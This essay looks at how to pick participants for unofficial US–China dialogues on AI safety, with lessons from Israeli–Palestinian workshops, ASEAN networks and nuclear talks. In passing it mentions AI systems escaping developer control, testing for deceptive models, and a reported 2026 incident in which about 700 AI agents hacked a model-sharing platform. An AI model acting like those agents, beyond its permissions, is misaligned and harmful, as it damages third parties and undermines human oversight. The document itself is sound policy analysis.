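# Choosing participants for unofficial AI safety dialogues between rival states

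## What unofficial dialogues are and who runs them on AI

Unofficial dialogues are private meetings in which people from rival states discuss a shared problem without negotiating for their governments. Think tanks and universities usually organise them, and the participants include retired diplomats and generals, scholars, scientists and company staff. Such meetings have covered nuclear weapons, regional conflicts and climate change for decades, and some now cover the dangers of artificial intelligence. Participants worry that terrorists or criminals will use AI for hacking or to build biological weapons, that one country will mistake a malfunctioning system for an attack, and that people will lose control of very capable systems. The United States and China make the most powerful models, so meetings between Americans and Chinese matter most here.

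### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks between states by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II talks are unofficial, and participants speak only for themselves, though some may have close government contacts. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials take part in a personal capacity alongside people from outside government.

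Suppose a deputy director from a foreign ministry, speaking in a personal capacity, tells a Track 1.5 meeting that six hours would be a sensible deadline for warning the other country about an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. The deputy director is only giving an opinion, and the ministry can disown it the next morning. In Track I talks, colleagues would have approved that figure beforehand, the other delegation would record it as the government's position, and the ministry would struggle to take it back. The other participants in the Track 1.5 meeting still know where the speaker works. They will wonder whether the minister agrees, and they can go home and ask their own government what it would think of a six-hour deadline.

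Participants in these dialogues speak in a personal capacity, but what they say may not stay private. In *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, the philanthropy adviser Founders Pledge recommends that conveners (the people or institutions that organise a dialogue and invite the participants) warn participants that their counterparts may hold several roles and may report everything to their governments. States can use the meetings to gather intelligence or to plant exaggerated claims about their military capabilities. Founders Pledge also sees a possible benefit in participants reporting to their governments, because it carries ideas into government faster.

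### How a conversation reaches a government

Suppose a dozen Americans and a dozen Chinese meet for two days, and by the second afternoon most of them agree that a warning about an AI incident should go out before anyone has worked out the cause. Their agreement has not yet changed policy. The idea still has to make its way into a government or company decision, a process called transfer.

An idea from a dialogue can spread in several ways. A former State Department official might brief two old colleagues the following week. A Chinese professor might publish an article on early warning that someone in a ministry reads. A participant who advises an AI company might persuade its security team to draft a template for such warnings. The idea might also have no effect for three years, until one of the younger Americans joins the National Security Council and remembers it. Founders Pledge considers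 this movement of ideas and people the main way the meetings have any effect, and it advises donors against funding dialogues with no link to policymaking.

Sarah Beran, the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council in 2022, described one use of unofficial dialogues to John Ruwitch for NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). China and the United States had stopped direct talks between their militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Beran and her government colleagues used unofficial meetings, known as Track II, to test their own ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. They then took the results into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks at their 2023 summit in Woodside, California.

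Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, makes a larger claim. In 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Shanahan told NPR that this "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, traces the agreement to an official meeting in May 2024 that otherwise went badly (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in its newsletter, aisafetychina). The two accounts could both be true, since unofficial talks may have prepared what officials later picked up. But it is hard for an outsider to check that the agreement was "only possible" because of those talks, and Shanahan took part in the dialogues he credits. Beran's story is better evidence because she was on the government side when the ideas came back and can name the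 steps, although by September 2026 she was about to become president of an organisation that runs Track II talks.

### Who runs the dialogues on AI

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) has the only published count, which lists eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two of them focused mainly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody seems to have published a newer figure, but the number has probably grown. In September 2026, former officials and policy experts described a busy network of meetings to NPR, even as the American and Chinese governments traded accusations over chip exports and the copying of American models.

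Two well-known series are the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together eminent scientists. NPR's interviews partly cover several others.

| Convener | Subject | Known participants or leaders | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, active in policy exchanges since 1972 | Several Track II dialogues | Sarah Beran, former diplomat and incoming president | Running in September 2026 |
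| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank | Economics, including AI | Scott Kennedy, China specialist | Running in September 2026 |
| Not public | AI | Samm Sacks, specialist in Chinese technology | Several discussions in Shanghai and Beijing, summer 2026 |
| Not public | Military uses of AI | Jack Shanahan, retired general | Shanahan described a recent shift in Chinese attitudes in September 2026 |

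All the participants in the table are American, which reflects who talks to American radio more than who attends. Outsiders trying to judge a dialogue therefore have very little information about its Chinese participants.

### Where the official talks stand

Before 2026 the US and Chinese governments had not formally discussed the risks of AI for two years. Aisafetychina reported that during President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May that year, China's foreign ministry announced that both presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks and wanted them to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminal groups. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope or content.

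The talks took about four months to start. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry described an exchange at that round as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI therefore entered official diplomacy as one item in trade talks that also covered tariffs and investment. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) reported that Bessent told journalists the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but that he did not explain how it would work.

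The two governments agreed to the proposal during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. They announced a regular dialogue, with its next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the two sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept to "artificial intelligence". More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

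On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, one of the Track II conveners in the table, that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A week later, neither side had explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

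It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?", 2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. No public report of it seems to have followed by early December.

### What is left for unofficial talks

One could argue that if the Treasury Secretary and a vice-premier are discussing AI, professors don't need to fly to Shanghai for unofficial meetings.

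The governments have agreed to a channel but have not said publicly what it will cover. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out the gaps in an October article about the November round, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two sides need to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They also have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if one side fails to report. A trade delegation seems unlikely to work through that list during tariff talks. An unofficial group can spend two days on a single definition, and it can include people who have tested AI models or staffed a crisis line. According to aisafetychina, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy proposed similar work before the May summit: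 technical exchanges on safety testing, scenario exercises, and a dialogue on terms and risk frameworks. Yuyuan Tantian's author talked to core Track II participants before writing the article, so some ideas may already be passing from unofficial to official talks.

The official arrangement also leaves out company staff. Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the proposed alert system, and an incident in July 2026 suggests how much it could matter. A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a case like that, the developer may well know what its agents were doing before any government does. How quickly one government can warn the other then depends on how quickly the company alerts its own government. Track II meetings can include the company staff who would have to give that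 alert.

Official talks could also stop again. China and the United States broke off military talks in 2022, and official discussion of AI lapsed between 2024 and 2026. The current thaw depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Amid new friction over advanced chips, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Founders Pledge counts protection against political change among the main reasons to fund unofficial dialogues, because people who have met for years can keep meeting when their governments will not, and officials can pick up their work when they return to the subject.

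Track II dialogues cannot replace official diplomacy. Kennedy, whose CSIS dialogue covers AI as part of economics, told NPR that such talks can buy time and prepare the ground but need some government support on both sides. Official disagreements also carry over into the unofficial meetings. American officials tend to worry about cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese officials think more about regime stability and making their own hardware. A badly run dialogue can get in the way of official diplomacy, so Founders Pledge tells conveners to keep the relevant governments informed.

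Official and unofficial talks also depend on people in different ways. When Bessent makes an offer to He Lifeng, it counts because Bessent is Treasury Secretary. The same offer from an ill-informed Treasury Secretary would still commit the United States, and a successor would take over the negotiations. In a Track II meeting, nobody can commit a government. If a retired general and a doctoral student each propose the same rule for AI in nuclear command, the general can probably get it in front of serving officers the following week and the student probably cannot. But the student may understand the technology far better, and a meeting full of generals might never have thought of the rule. A convener therefore has to decide what a dialogue is for before deciding whom to invite.

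## Setting the purpose and weighing standing, access and candour

Nadim Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, reviewed published accounts of workshops between hostile communities and found that most conveners had left their goals undefined or had named something as general as contributing to peace. Rouhana treats participants as the means by which a workshop changes anything beyond the workshop itself. If so, a convener who cannot say what should change has no good way to decide whom to invite.

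A specific purpose, such as "finding out whether both governments could accept a 24-hour deadline for reporting an AI incident", helps a convener choose participants. It calls for people who know what happens inside a government after a report comes in, and who will admit it if the deadline is unrealistic. "Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe" is too vague to help a convener choose between a retired general and a machine-learning researcher.

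### Standing, access and candour

Whatever the purpose, a convener has to weigh three qualities in each possible participant. Standing is the respect a participant commands at home and on the other side, which makes others take the dialogue seriously. Access is the ability to get a message to decision-makers and have it heard. Candour is the freedom and willingness to depart from official positions and admit doubts. A participant who has one of these qualities may lack another. A Nobel laureate may have standing in both countries but know nobody in either government, while an obscure professor who taught many of a ministry's officials may have excellent access.

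Standing abroad can even damage standing at home. From 1957, the Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear weapons. President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges, according to *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

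The sharpest conflict is between access and candour. At unofficial nuclear talks that Founders Pledge helped to fund, Chinese delegates assured the Americans that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. The assurance was worth hearing only because the delegates might know what their government thought. But people with that kind of access have to be careful, because their words may be taken as Chinese policy. If a delegate had suggested that a nuclear threat might sometimes work, the Americans could have reported a change in Chinese doctrine, and the delegate's superiors would have wanted an explanation. Most people in that position therefore stay close to the official line.

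*Track 2 Diplomacy* (Job, 2003) quotes a regular participant in the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network for unofficial talks on regional security. The participant said that officials who open with "this is my personal view" invariably go on to give their government's position. Listeners expect this and are confused when an official doesn't. So an official who risks speaking freely may gain little from it, because the others will search the remark for a government signal.

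Someone with no government ties can say almost anything, but officials don't have much reason to listen. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, and Stephen Cohen had noticed this problem by 1976. In *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, they considered whether the conditions that help participants change their minds might conflict with those needed to get the changes into policy, and they discussed the choice of participants alongside this question.

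### Kelman's case for influential people without office

Kelman ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians over several decades, usually inviting people who were close to power but held no office at the time. He looked back on this work in a journal issue about his career, edited by Wessells, McKay and Roe (2010) as part of *Pioneers in Peace Psychology*. His participants included members of parliament, party leaders, former ministers and generals, newspaper editors, and academics who wrote for the press or had advised governments. Most workshops had three to six people from each side. Kelman wanted participants near the political centre of their own societies, but they also had to be interested in a negotiated solution and willing to sit with the other side as equals.

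Kelman reasoned that when nobody present could commit a government, people could ask why the other side feared a proposal, admit what their own side could not accept, and try out ideas they might soon drop. Because the participants were influential, they could carry the ideas that survived into political debate and decisions, which Kelman (1998), in *Interactive Problem Solving*, called the ultimate goal of the workshops.

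His best evidence comes from a group of influential Israelis and Palestinians who agreed in 1990 to meet three times over the following year. Shortly after the third meeting, official Arab–Israeli negotiations began in Madrid, and four of the six Palestinian members joined the official negotiating team. A year later the Labor Party won Israel's election, and several Israeli members took high positions in the new administration. These appointments gave the workshop access to both governments, but several people left the group because of their new jobs, and it lost some of the members who could explore ideas without speaking for anyone.

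Kelman found this encouraging, and it shows that he could identify people who would later serve in government. It is weaker evidence that the workshops changed what those people did there, because anyone choosing politically influential Palestinians in 1990 would probably have chosen some future negotiators. Kelman believed that his work, along with many other efforts, played a "modest but not insignificant role" in preparing the Oslo Agreement of 1993, but he acknowledged that he had no systematic evidence for this.

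### Kraft's autonomy dilemma

Whole institutions can face the same conflict. Kraft (2000), in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track 2 Diplomacy in Southeast Asia*, studied ASEAN-ISIS, a network of policy institutes from countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). From 1993 its representatives met ASEAN's foreign ministers every year, better access than almost any AI dialogue is likely to get. But the institutes had to stay on good terms with those ministers, and some of the newer members were government agencies and behaved as such. Kraft's "autonomy dilemma" is that the government ties that give unofficial groups their influence also make them less willing to criticise.

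In 1997 Hun Sen seized power in Cambodia just before the country was due to join ASEAN. Some members of the network drafted a statement criticising the coup. Others objected that it would break ASEAN's rule against interfering in a member's internal affairs, and the network never released it. The draft still reached some foreign ministers. It failed completely as a public position, but would have partly succeeded if its purpose had been to tell ministers what regional experts thought.

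Kraft also looked at what he called Track 3, meetings of campaigners, charities and independent scholars who were openly critical of governments. They could speak freely, but few of their listeners were able and willing to act. He suggested bringing them together with the well-connected institutes, which could pass their ideas on to officials.

Kraft was less hopeful of escaping the dilemma when he returned to it in 2009. CSCAP had accepted China's demand that it never discuss Taiwan, and Taiwanese scholars could attend only from a list approved in advance, but its study groups' reports now had a prominent place in some official regional meetings. Kraft concluded that Track II might have to accept the dilemma. CSCAP's bargain looks defensible for a group that mainly wanted to supply officials with ideas on other subjects, but it would have been a poor one for a group meant to reduce the danger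 of a war over Taiwan.

Privately funded AI dialogues may have more freedom than Kraft's institutes, at least on the American side. But a convener who values direct access to a ministry should ask which subjects the participants now avoid.

### Criteria for individual participants

Guest and colleagues offer the most direct advice on choosing people for AI dialogues. They took their criteria from two handbooks by experienced practitioners, one by Peter Jones and one by Heidi and Guy Burgess, and adapted them slightly. Participants should:

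- see the problem realistically and appreciate how hard it may be to solve, both technically and politically
- tend to follow the dialogue's rules and norms
- have good connections to the groups that the dialogue hopes to influence
- be ready to look beyond official positions and develop new ideas
- want to solve the problem
- have good interpersonal skills
- have a reputation for being thoughtful, honest and trustworthy

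Good connections are a large part of access, candour is mostly a readiness to look beyond official positions, and a reputation for honesty contributes to standing. The other four criteria mostly concern whether someone will be useful in discussion. They matter because even a famous, well-connected person can ruin a meeting by lecturing the other participants throughout.

Guest and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind the criteria is thin. They found little work on AI safety dialogues, so they combined three sources. They did an unsystematic search for similar events and chose three: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar Conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a series of AI workshops that began in 2019 and did not centre on catastrophic risks. They read the literature on Track II, mostly the same two handbooks, which are mainly about ending violent conflicts, often between groups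 within one country. They also drew on their own knowledge of AI governance, but had limited experience of safety dialogues. They tell organisers to ignore a recommendation where the reasoning behind it does not apply.

None of this compares dialogues that followed the criteria with dialogues that didn't, so a convener should treat the criteria as sensible advice from practitioners. They leave out technical knowledge, perhaps because Guest and colleagues had already assumed that most participants would have a background in AI. They also aren't ranked by importance, so they don't help a convener decide whether to invite someone who is honest and well connected but never departs from the official line. That decision depends on what the meeting is for.

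### Matching people to four purposes

If the purpose is shared technical understanding, expertise matters most, followed by the candour to say "our test doesn't work very well". Fame and access matter much less. American and Chinese researchers might want to know, for example, whether they mean the same thing by "loss of control", or whether a test that catches a deceptive model in one country would catch it in the other. Most participants should be people who do the research themselves, including junior ones, with perhaps one or two policy people on each side to explain which distinctions would matter to a government. Founders Pledge credits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which it has also supported, with helping both sides reach a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy". Guest and colleagues think technical questions are a good place to build the habit of working together, because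 such questions more often have right answers.

Testing policy ideas requires more candour and a different kind of knowledge, because participants need to know how their own government would react to a proposal and be free to say so. The best participants have often worked in government recently enough to know its habits. A few technical experts should join them to point out when a proposal depends on something no model developer can measure. Participants also need some access to officials, because they may have to go home, ask a former colleague and come back with an answer. Officials sometimes use such meetings to float an idea they would rather not propose themselves, as Sarah Beran's White House colleagues did over military talks. Public prominence helps little and can make participants more cautious.

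When the purpose is to prepare official talks, access becomes the priority. After Oslo, Kelman closed his earlier workshop and set up a new group to work on the hardest questions that the agreement had postponed. Its highly influential members held 15 full meetings between 1994 and 1999 and drafted four papers, which were available when officials discussed those questions in 2000. The Camp David summit that summer still failed. Kelman blamed this largely on a lack of preparatory work in which the two sides explored options together, although his own group had spent five years doing such work. The group evidently found it harder to get negotiators to use its papers than to write them. A convener preparing for the US–China AI dialogue should therefore want several people on each side who can brief the negotiators or may soon join them.

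Technical experts are still necessary. During negotiations over a nuclear test ban, Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to tell earthquakes from secret explosions, and Soviet participants at Pugwash reacted badly. Scientists there proposed sealed "black box" seismic detectors instead, an idea that officials with excellent access but no knowledge of seismology could not have come up with. Founders Pledge reports that President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. The final treaty did not use the boxes, but the proposal helped move deadlocked talks.

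A public warning depends mainly on the standing of the participants. Readers will mostly look at who signed it, so participants should be people whom journalists and officials in both countries already respect, and they must be willing to sign publicly. Guest and colleagues think signatures from both countries are particularly useful because they may make each side less tempted to neglect safety on the assumption that the other will too. They also note that keeping the list of participants secret makes it easier for some people to attend and speak freely, but that a statement from anonymous experts will probably attract less attention. They suggest naming some participants and saying openly that others attended.

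Suppose a convener gathers six famous American scientists and six famous Chinese ones, and all twelve sign a statement that governments must be able to shut down any AI system. Newspapers in both countries cover it. The convener is delighted and invites the same twelve back to test a proposal that each government should tell the other within 24 hours if an AI system escapes its developer's control.

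The second meeting goes badly. Nobody knows which American agency would receive the developer's report, whether its lawyers would let it tell China anything during a criminal investigation, or how many people in Beijing would have to approve a message to Washington. All twelve think early warning is a good idea, so nobody raises the objections a sceptical official would. By the evening they have agreed that governments should notify each other "as soon as possible", which any of them could have proposed before the meeting.

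A better group for that question might include a former National Security Council official, a Chinese scholar who advises a ministry, people who have handled security incidents at AI companies, and a retired officer who has staffed a military hotline. Several of them might refuse to sign a public statement, and few newspapers would report it if they did, but they could quickly tell the convener whether 24 hours was realistic.

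### When one person has all three qualities

The conflict between access and candour is weakest when a government has not yet made up its mind. While the rules for the new US–China incident channel are still undecided, for example, a well-connected adviser can speculate about which incidents should count without contradicting anyone. After the two governments agree on a definition, the same adviser will have to be more careful.

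A person can also acquire standing, access and candour at different times. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s. In 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, a Czech with links to both Pugwash and Czech intelligence, surprised him by saying that the Soviet Union worried about a rapprochement between the United States and China. Kissinger had no official line on China to defend at the time, and two years later he became National Security Advisor and could act on the information. Founders Pledge, which takes the story from the historian Niall Ferguson, doubts that the conversation made a decisive difference, since Kissinger might well have seen the opportunity without Pugwash. Former officials who may return to government are attractive participants because they too can speak without an official line to defend and may later gain access.

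Candour also depends on the setting. Organisers and participants told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in formal sessions and speak more frankly in side conversations, sometimes over drinks. This may be partly because formal sessions are easier to monitor. Participants may need to be heard giving the official position there, but they can choose which parts of a private conversation to report. A convener should therefore be slow to drop someone who is stiff on the first morning. Long dinners and a rule against attributing remarks to individuals may do more for candour than replacing that person.

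### When a group can supply what its members lack

A convener will rarely find a dozen people who each have standing, access and candour, but a group can sometimes have all three if different members supply different qualities. At times during the Cold War, American scientists had detailed knowledge of nuclear dangers but were not close to policymaking, while Soviet scientists knew less but had better access to their own leaders. Founders Pledge, drawing on Matthew Evangelista's history of these contacts, recounts that by working together the two groups could get ideas to people whom the Americans would never have reached alone. An AI dialogue could work similarly if an independent researcher explains an awkward finding and a ministry adviser reports it to officials at home.

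This works only if the participants trust each other's judgement and are honest about how much influence they have. Suppose a company researcher says that AI developers should share their safety test results, and a month later the researcher's employer refuses to share any. Chinese participants who thought the researcher spoke for the company may feel deceived. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure from the start that participants understand the limits of each other's influence.

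Adding people can also make a group less frank. A scholar may say less when an official from the same country is present, particularly if that official influences the scholar's funding or promotion. Guest and colleagues suggest moving difficult questions to smaller working groups, which would let a convener temporarily separate the scholar from the official.

ASEAN-ISIS had some members who were willing to criticise Hun Sen and others with close government ties, so in principle it had both candour and access. But when the network tried to issue a joint statement on Cambodia, the objections of its more cautious members were enough to stop it. If a group must agree on every word, its least free members largely decide what it can say. For a public warning, a convener can avoid this by letting people sign as individuals and letting others stay silent. When the purpose is to test ideas or prepare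 official talks, the participants may not need a joint text, since each can take home whatever seems useful.

The convener can also supply some of the access that participants lack. In June 2010, members of a later Israeli–Palestinian group worked out what the US government might do to advance negotiations and asked Kelman's team to take the ideas to American officials.

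## Choosing between serving officials, retired officials and independent experts

Inviting serving officials is the most direct way to give a dialogue access to a government, but they may not be free to discuss current policy. Retired officials can speak freely, but their knowledge may be out of date. Since 2025, the Pentagon has also made it much harder for its staff to attend meetings that outsiders organise, which is a practical problem for American conveners.

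### Serving officials

A serving official knows what the government is working on now and can take an idea straight to the office that would have to carry it out. Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace writes that Track 1.5 meetings let officials get reactions to a tentative proposal before it enters formal policymaking, and give them somewhere to talk if official negotiations collapse. Staats also sees a case for leaving officials out, since experts sometimes talk more openly without them and find a way past a deadlock.

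Suppose a Chinese participant asks an American official who works on the new AI incident channel whether the theft of a powerful model would count as an incident. Two agencies may disagree about this, but saying so would reveal an internal dispute to a foreign government, so the official replies that the matter is under review. A former colleague across the table could have guessed at the disagreement, but keeps quiet to avoid causing embarrassment.

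The government also loses some deniability, because it is harder to disown someone who manages the policy than a professor.

Serving officials have excellent access while they hold the job. American diplomats and military officers usually change posts every few years, and a China specialist who moves to an embassy in Africa can no longer do much for a dialogue about AI. A successor may take over the seat but will not have the same relationships with the other participants.

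### Permission from the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew senior officials from the Aspen Security Forum, an annual conference, citing the "evil of globalism". Its chief spokesman then announced that the public affairs office would vet every event to which defence officials were invited, according to *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events after pulling officials* (Bertuca, 2025). An email to staff on 24 July suspended participation in all think-tank and research events until further notice, according to a Politico report cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2025).

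The total suspension gave way to a system of approvals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the principles in a memo of 15 September 2025, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Implementation of Department of the Navy Guidance on Marine Corps Personnel Participation* (2025) applies them. Marines and civilian staff acting in an official capacity need written approval to speak at, or even attend, an event with a non-federal host. For a colonel, the first general or senior civilian executive in the chain of command decides. The request must identify the host and, if known, the other participants, state whether the meeting is off the record, and explain how attending would benefit the department. Military-to-military meetings and events that the department hosts are exempt.

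A private dialogue fits these rules badly. A convener may have promised the Chinese participants that their names will stay confidential, but the American officer needs those names for the request. The memo also favours events with "broad audiences", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), whereas a Track 1.5 dialogue admits perhaps two dozen people and publishes little. A convener could point to another part of the memo, which encourages staff to hear a wide range of views and does not require hosts to agree with the department.

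Track 1.5 participants may be subject to the rules even when they speak in a personal capacity. That phrase only tells the other participants whose opinions they are hearing. The Marine Corps may still consider an officer who attends during working hours, because of the job, to be there in an official capacity. The convener should leave that question to the officer's own lawyers and get their answer before telling anyone that the officer is coming.

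The restrictions were still in force in late November 2026, though they are not a complete ban. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that some top officials had attended think-tank events since the vetting began. But the administration barred Pentagon officials from the Halifax International Security Forum in Canada, which defence secretaries from both parties used to attend. *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican at the forum, said officials had to get permission for think-tank events and expected little change from the previous year or so. That month Hegseth also signed a classified memo limiting conferences and think-tank events with Canadian personnel, according to people familiar with it cited in *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops* (Slayton, 2026). A convener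 can hardly expect quick approval for a meeting with Chinese officers if one with Canadians now needs special care.

These rules cover only the Defense Department. Officials at the State Department or the Treasury have to ask their own agencies, and Chinese participants need separate approvals.

### Fifteen years of nuclear talks with officials at the table

The China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue is the best-documented test of what serving officials add. It met from 2004 to 2019, usually twice a year, in Beijing and Hawaii. The members were think-tank experts, retired officials and officers, and serving officials and officers acting in a private capacity. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for almost all of it, and the two Chinese partner institutions had ties to the military and the foreign ministry. A retired four-star officer was to lead the American side in Beijing.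 *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that only a few officials came at first, but their number grew.

*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reports that nobody from China's nuclear missile force attended the first few rounds of the dialogue. From the late 2000s its representatives sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table and some presented papers, at first only retired officers and then serving ones. Americans had almost no other chance to hear from them.

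The participants needed three to five years to trust each other enough for frank side conversations, and about as long to agree on what basic terms meant. "Deterrence", for example, sounded like blackmail to the Chinese participants. By the late 2000s, the Chinese participants had begun to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. The Americans learned from these disagreements which questions Beijing had not settled.

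The United States had also hoped that the dialogue would lead to official nuclear talks, but it never did. After repeated American requests, Chinese participants began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 dialogue was going well. The Americans objected that the dialogue could not replace official diplomacy. In 2010 they offered a detailed briefing on their new nuclear policy only through official talks, but China turned it down.

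The danger of filling an unofficial dialogue with serving officials is that a reluctant government can get much of what it wants from official talks without agreeing to hold them. This was probably not decisive in China's case. China also feared that official talks would bring pressure to reveal more about its much smaller nuclear force, and it would have feared this whoever attended the unofficial ones.

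The dialogue declined from 2018. The Chinese side did not hold the Beijing meetings due in 2018 and 2019, sent less senior people to Hawaii, and in May 2019 brought nobody from the missile force. The Americans then suspended the series. Santoro and Gromoll judged it a mixed success: the two sides understood each other much better and had built lasting relationships, but they had not started official talks. Both men had attended many rounds, Santoro had helped to organise them, and the agency that funded the dialogue also sponsored the assessment. These ties are a reason to treat their praise with some caution, and they make the admission of failure easier to believe.

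Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, was less sure that the meetings had mattered, and thought nobody could tell whether they had helped bring about official talks or had been "talk shops" whose members knew decision-makers but could not change their minds. Much of the funding had ended by then, but unofficial contact continued. Scholars from both countries met in Beijing in autumn 2019, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) describes more recent Track II dialogues on nuclear weapons.

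### Hearing from officials without seating them

Officials can attend as observers, as the Chinese missile officers did at first. A silent observer hears the discussion directly and commits the government to very little. But other participants may still talk less freely in front of one, and Marines, at least, need the same approval to observe as to speak.

Briefing serving officials before and after a meeting is often better than inviting them to it. The organisers of the nuclear dialogue consulted the State and Defense departments beforehand about timing, subjects and the messages they wanted to send, and afterwards told them what had happened. A briefing in an official's own office probably avoids the Pentagon's rules on outside events, because the government is the host. The official can also ask questions that would be unwise to ask in front of the other side.

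If officials supply too many of the messages, participants become couriers and have less reason to say what they think. A convener might therefore ask officials which questions they want answered and let the participants decide how to raise them.

Sarah Beran's office at the National Security Council used Track II dialogues to test ways of restoring the military talks that China cut off in August 2022. She did not tell NPR which dialogues these were, who attended them or who put the ideas to the Chinese.

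China might well have restored the talks anyway once Xi had decided to meet Biden in November 2023, so the example supports only the modest claim that the dialogues gave Beran's office early reactions to specific options, which it had the authority to use. A convener can try to repeat this by finding an official with an unanswered question before choosing participants.

### Retired officials

Retired officials know how a government reaches decisions and can usually speak without asking permission. They can explain why a particular office would block a proposal that seems sensible, and then call someone there to check. They still cannot reveal secrets they learned in government, and they may only be guessing about current policy.

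Retired officials lose access as former colleagues retire or change jobs and are replaced by people who have never worked with them. They also lose it as their knowledge goes out of date, which happens fast with AI. An official who left the White House in January 2025, for example, never worked on the incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026. But serving officials have a reason to keep in touch with someone who may become their boss, so they may answer a former official's calls more quickly as an election approaches.

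A change of administration can end access suddenly. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025) interpreted the think-tank suspension as a signal that the Pentagon would now distrust experts whom earlier White Houses had courted. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at a Washington think tank, told The Washington Times, "Think tanks, I hate to say it, we don't matter." Analysts told the newspaper that a Democratic or more moderate Republican president could reverse many of the restrictions, so people who have lost access may regain it.

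This makes it risky to fill the American seats with friends from one administration. A convener can include appointees from both parties and add retired military officers or career civil servants, who may still know people in office whichever party wins. It also helps to ask each candidate when a serving official last called them for advice on the subject. A candidate who can only describe calls they made to officials probably has less access than their old title suggests.

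The Ottawa Dialogue between India and Pakistan relied heavily on retired officials. Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa, who wrote one of the handbooks behind the selection criteria for AI dialogues, has led its many meetings. After rounds in Ottawa and Bangkok, the group met in Copenhagen in June 2010 and recommended five steps to make the two countries' nuclear relationship more stable, Rediff reported. Jacob (2011), who took part in a later meeting in Palo Alto, listed among the participants a former Pakistani foreign secretary, a retired Indian vice admiral, a former Pakistani ambassador to India, and a retired Pakistani brigadier who had directed arms control work. Several academics also attended.

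The retired officers could discuss the details of military proposals with authority. In 2012 a related group met in Lahore and agreed on a plan to demilitarise Siachen, a disputed area where both countries keep troops, according to the University of Ottawa's *India–Pakistan experts agree on confidence-building measures at Lahore meeting* (2012). The University of Ottawa (2013) announced that the nuclear group agreed a year later on steps to lower nuclear tension and reduce arsenals.

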